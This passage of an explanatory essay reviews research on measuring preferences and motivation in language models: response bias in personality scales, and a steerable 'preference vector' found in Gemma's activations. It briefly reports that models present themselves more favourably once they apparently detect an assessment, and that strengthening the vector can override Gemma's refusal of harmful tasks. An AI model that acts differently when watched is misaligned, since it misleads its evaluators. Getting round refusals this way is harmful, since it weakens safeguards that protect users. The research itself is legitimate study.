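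*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that if invariance fails between people and language models, either the test is flawed or the property works differently in models, if they have it at all. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that a failure may mean only that the method doesn't suit a computer system, in which case researchers should redesign the test before giving up on the property.

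There is now strong evidence that some human scales do fail. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a battery of personality and risk-taking measures. They treat each answer as a midpoint *m*, plus or minus the trait, plus a bias:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise.

Here *θ* is the trait, and *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. The bias *b* is a tendency to give high or low numbers whatever the item is about. The Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, for example, uses a scale from 1 to 7. An interested person with *θ* = 6 and no bias gives the item "I enjoyed doing this activity very much" a 6 and the reversed item "I thought this was a boring activity" a 2. A model with a neutral *θ* of 4 and a bias of 2 gives both items a 6. With five ordinary items and one reversed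 one, that model would average 5.3 and seem rather interested.

Differences in a trait make respondents' answers to ordinary and reversed items correlate negatively, while differences in response bias make them correlate positively. For the five personality traits, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people. The bias was smaller in more capable models but didn't disappear.

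None of these scales measured intrinsic motivation, and most of the models were fairly small. The result also concerns differences between models. A general tendency to give high numbers would raise both ratings, so it can't explain why Nahum and colleagues' models rated coding far above counting to a billion. But because of that tendency, we can't safely conclude that one model is more motivated than another, or that an average rating of 75 is high.

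Other failures are harder to correct by adding reversed items. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire don't fall into the five groups that human answers do, even where the answers seem consistent with each other. Models also give answers that make them look better as a questionnaire goes on, apparently because they detect that they are being assessed.

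Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), which concerns cultural values, notes that the human surveys it discusses don't achieve it even between human populations, so a test shouldn't be dismissed for any small failure. But the people in those surveys at least get tired, have limited time and know what boredom is like, which is part of why free-choice time can measure their interest. A language model that spends ten more turns on a puzzle gives up nothing else it would have done, so the same persistence may need a different explanation.

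### Changing a preference inside the network

The theorem about planners and rewards assumes an observer who sees only behaviour. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity have more evidence, and Gilg and colleagues used that access to alter a preference directly. They fitted utilities to the task choices of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and looked for a weighted sum of each network's internal activity that would predict those utilities. They call the list of weights the preference vector.

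The vector's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with Gemma's actual preferences and 0.94 with Qwen's. They remained good for subjects the researchers had left out when fitting the vector. The vector scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when Gemma was the assistant, but the order flipped when Gemma was the evil character. Scores from a comparison system that processed only the text didn't flip, so the vector seems to follow what the model currently favours and not just what the task is about.

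In the main experiment, the researchers added the vector to Gemma's activity while the model read one task and subtracted the vector while it read the other. The probability that Gemma chose a given task was about 0.01 or about 0.99, depending on the direction of the change. A random change of the same size had no effect.

This is some evidence against the possibility that Gemma wants nothing. If Gemma had a separate fixed rule for each kind of request, we wouldn't expect adjusting one vector to control its choices among tasks as different as mathematics and fiction. We could also call the vector a measure of dislike that the network tries to minimise, but both labels would describe the same mechanism, so it doesn't matter which one we use.

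However, the method worked on only one model. On Qwen, where the predictions were better, changing the activity had no comparable effect. A pattern that predicts a preference evidently does not always control it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports something similar for a model's preference between sooner and later outcomes. A network processes text in successive layers. The researchers could read this preference best in layer 26, but changing it there worked poorly, while changes in layers 19 to 22 worked.

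It is also unclear whether Gemma's vector represents liking a task. The vector distinguishes true statements from false ones, and strengthening it can override the model's refusal to do harmful things. Both findings would make sense if it stood for something broader, like "the right thing to produce here". A model that favoured tasks because they usually earn approval could have such a vector too.

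Researchers could combine the two experiments to help identify the motive. They could change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and check whether the preference vector's score for the same task changes. If the score rose whenever the model learned that the grader favours the task, the preference would be at least partly for approval. If the score stayed the same, approval would be a less likely source.
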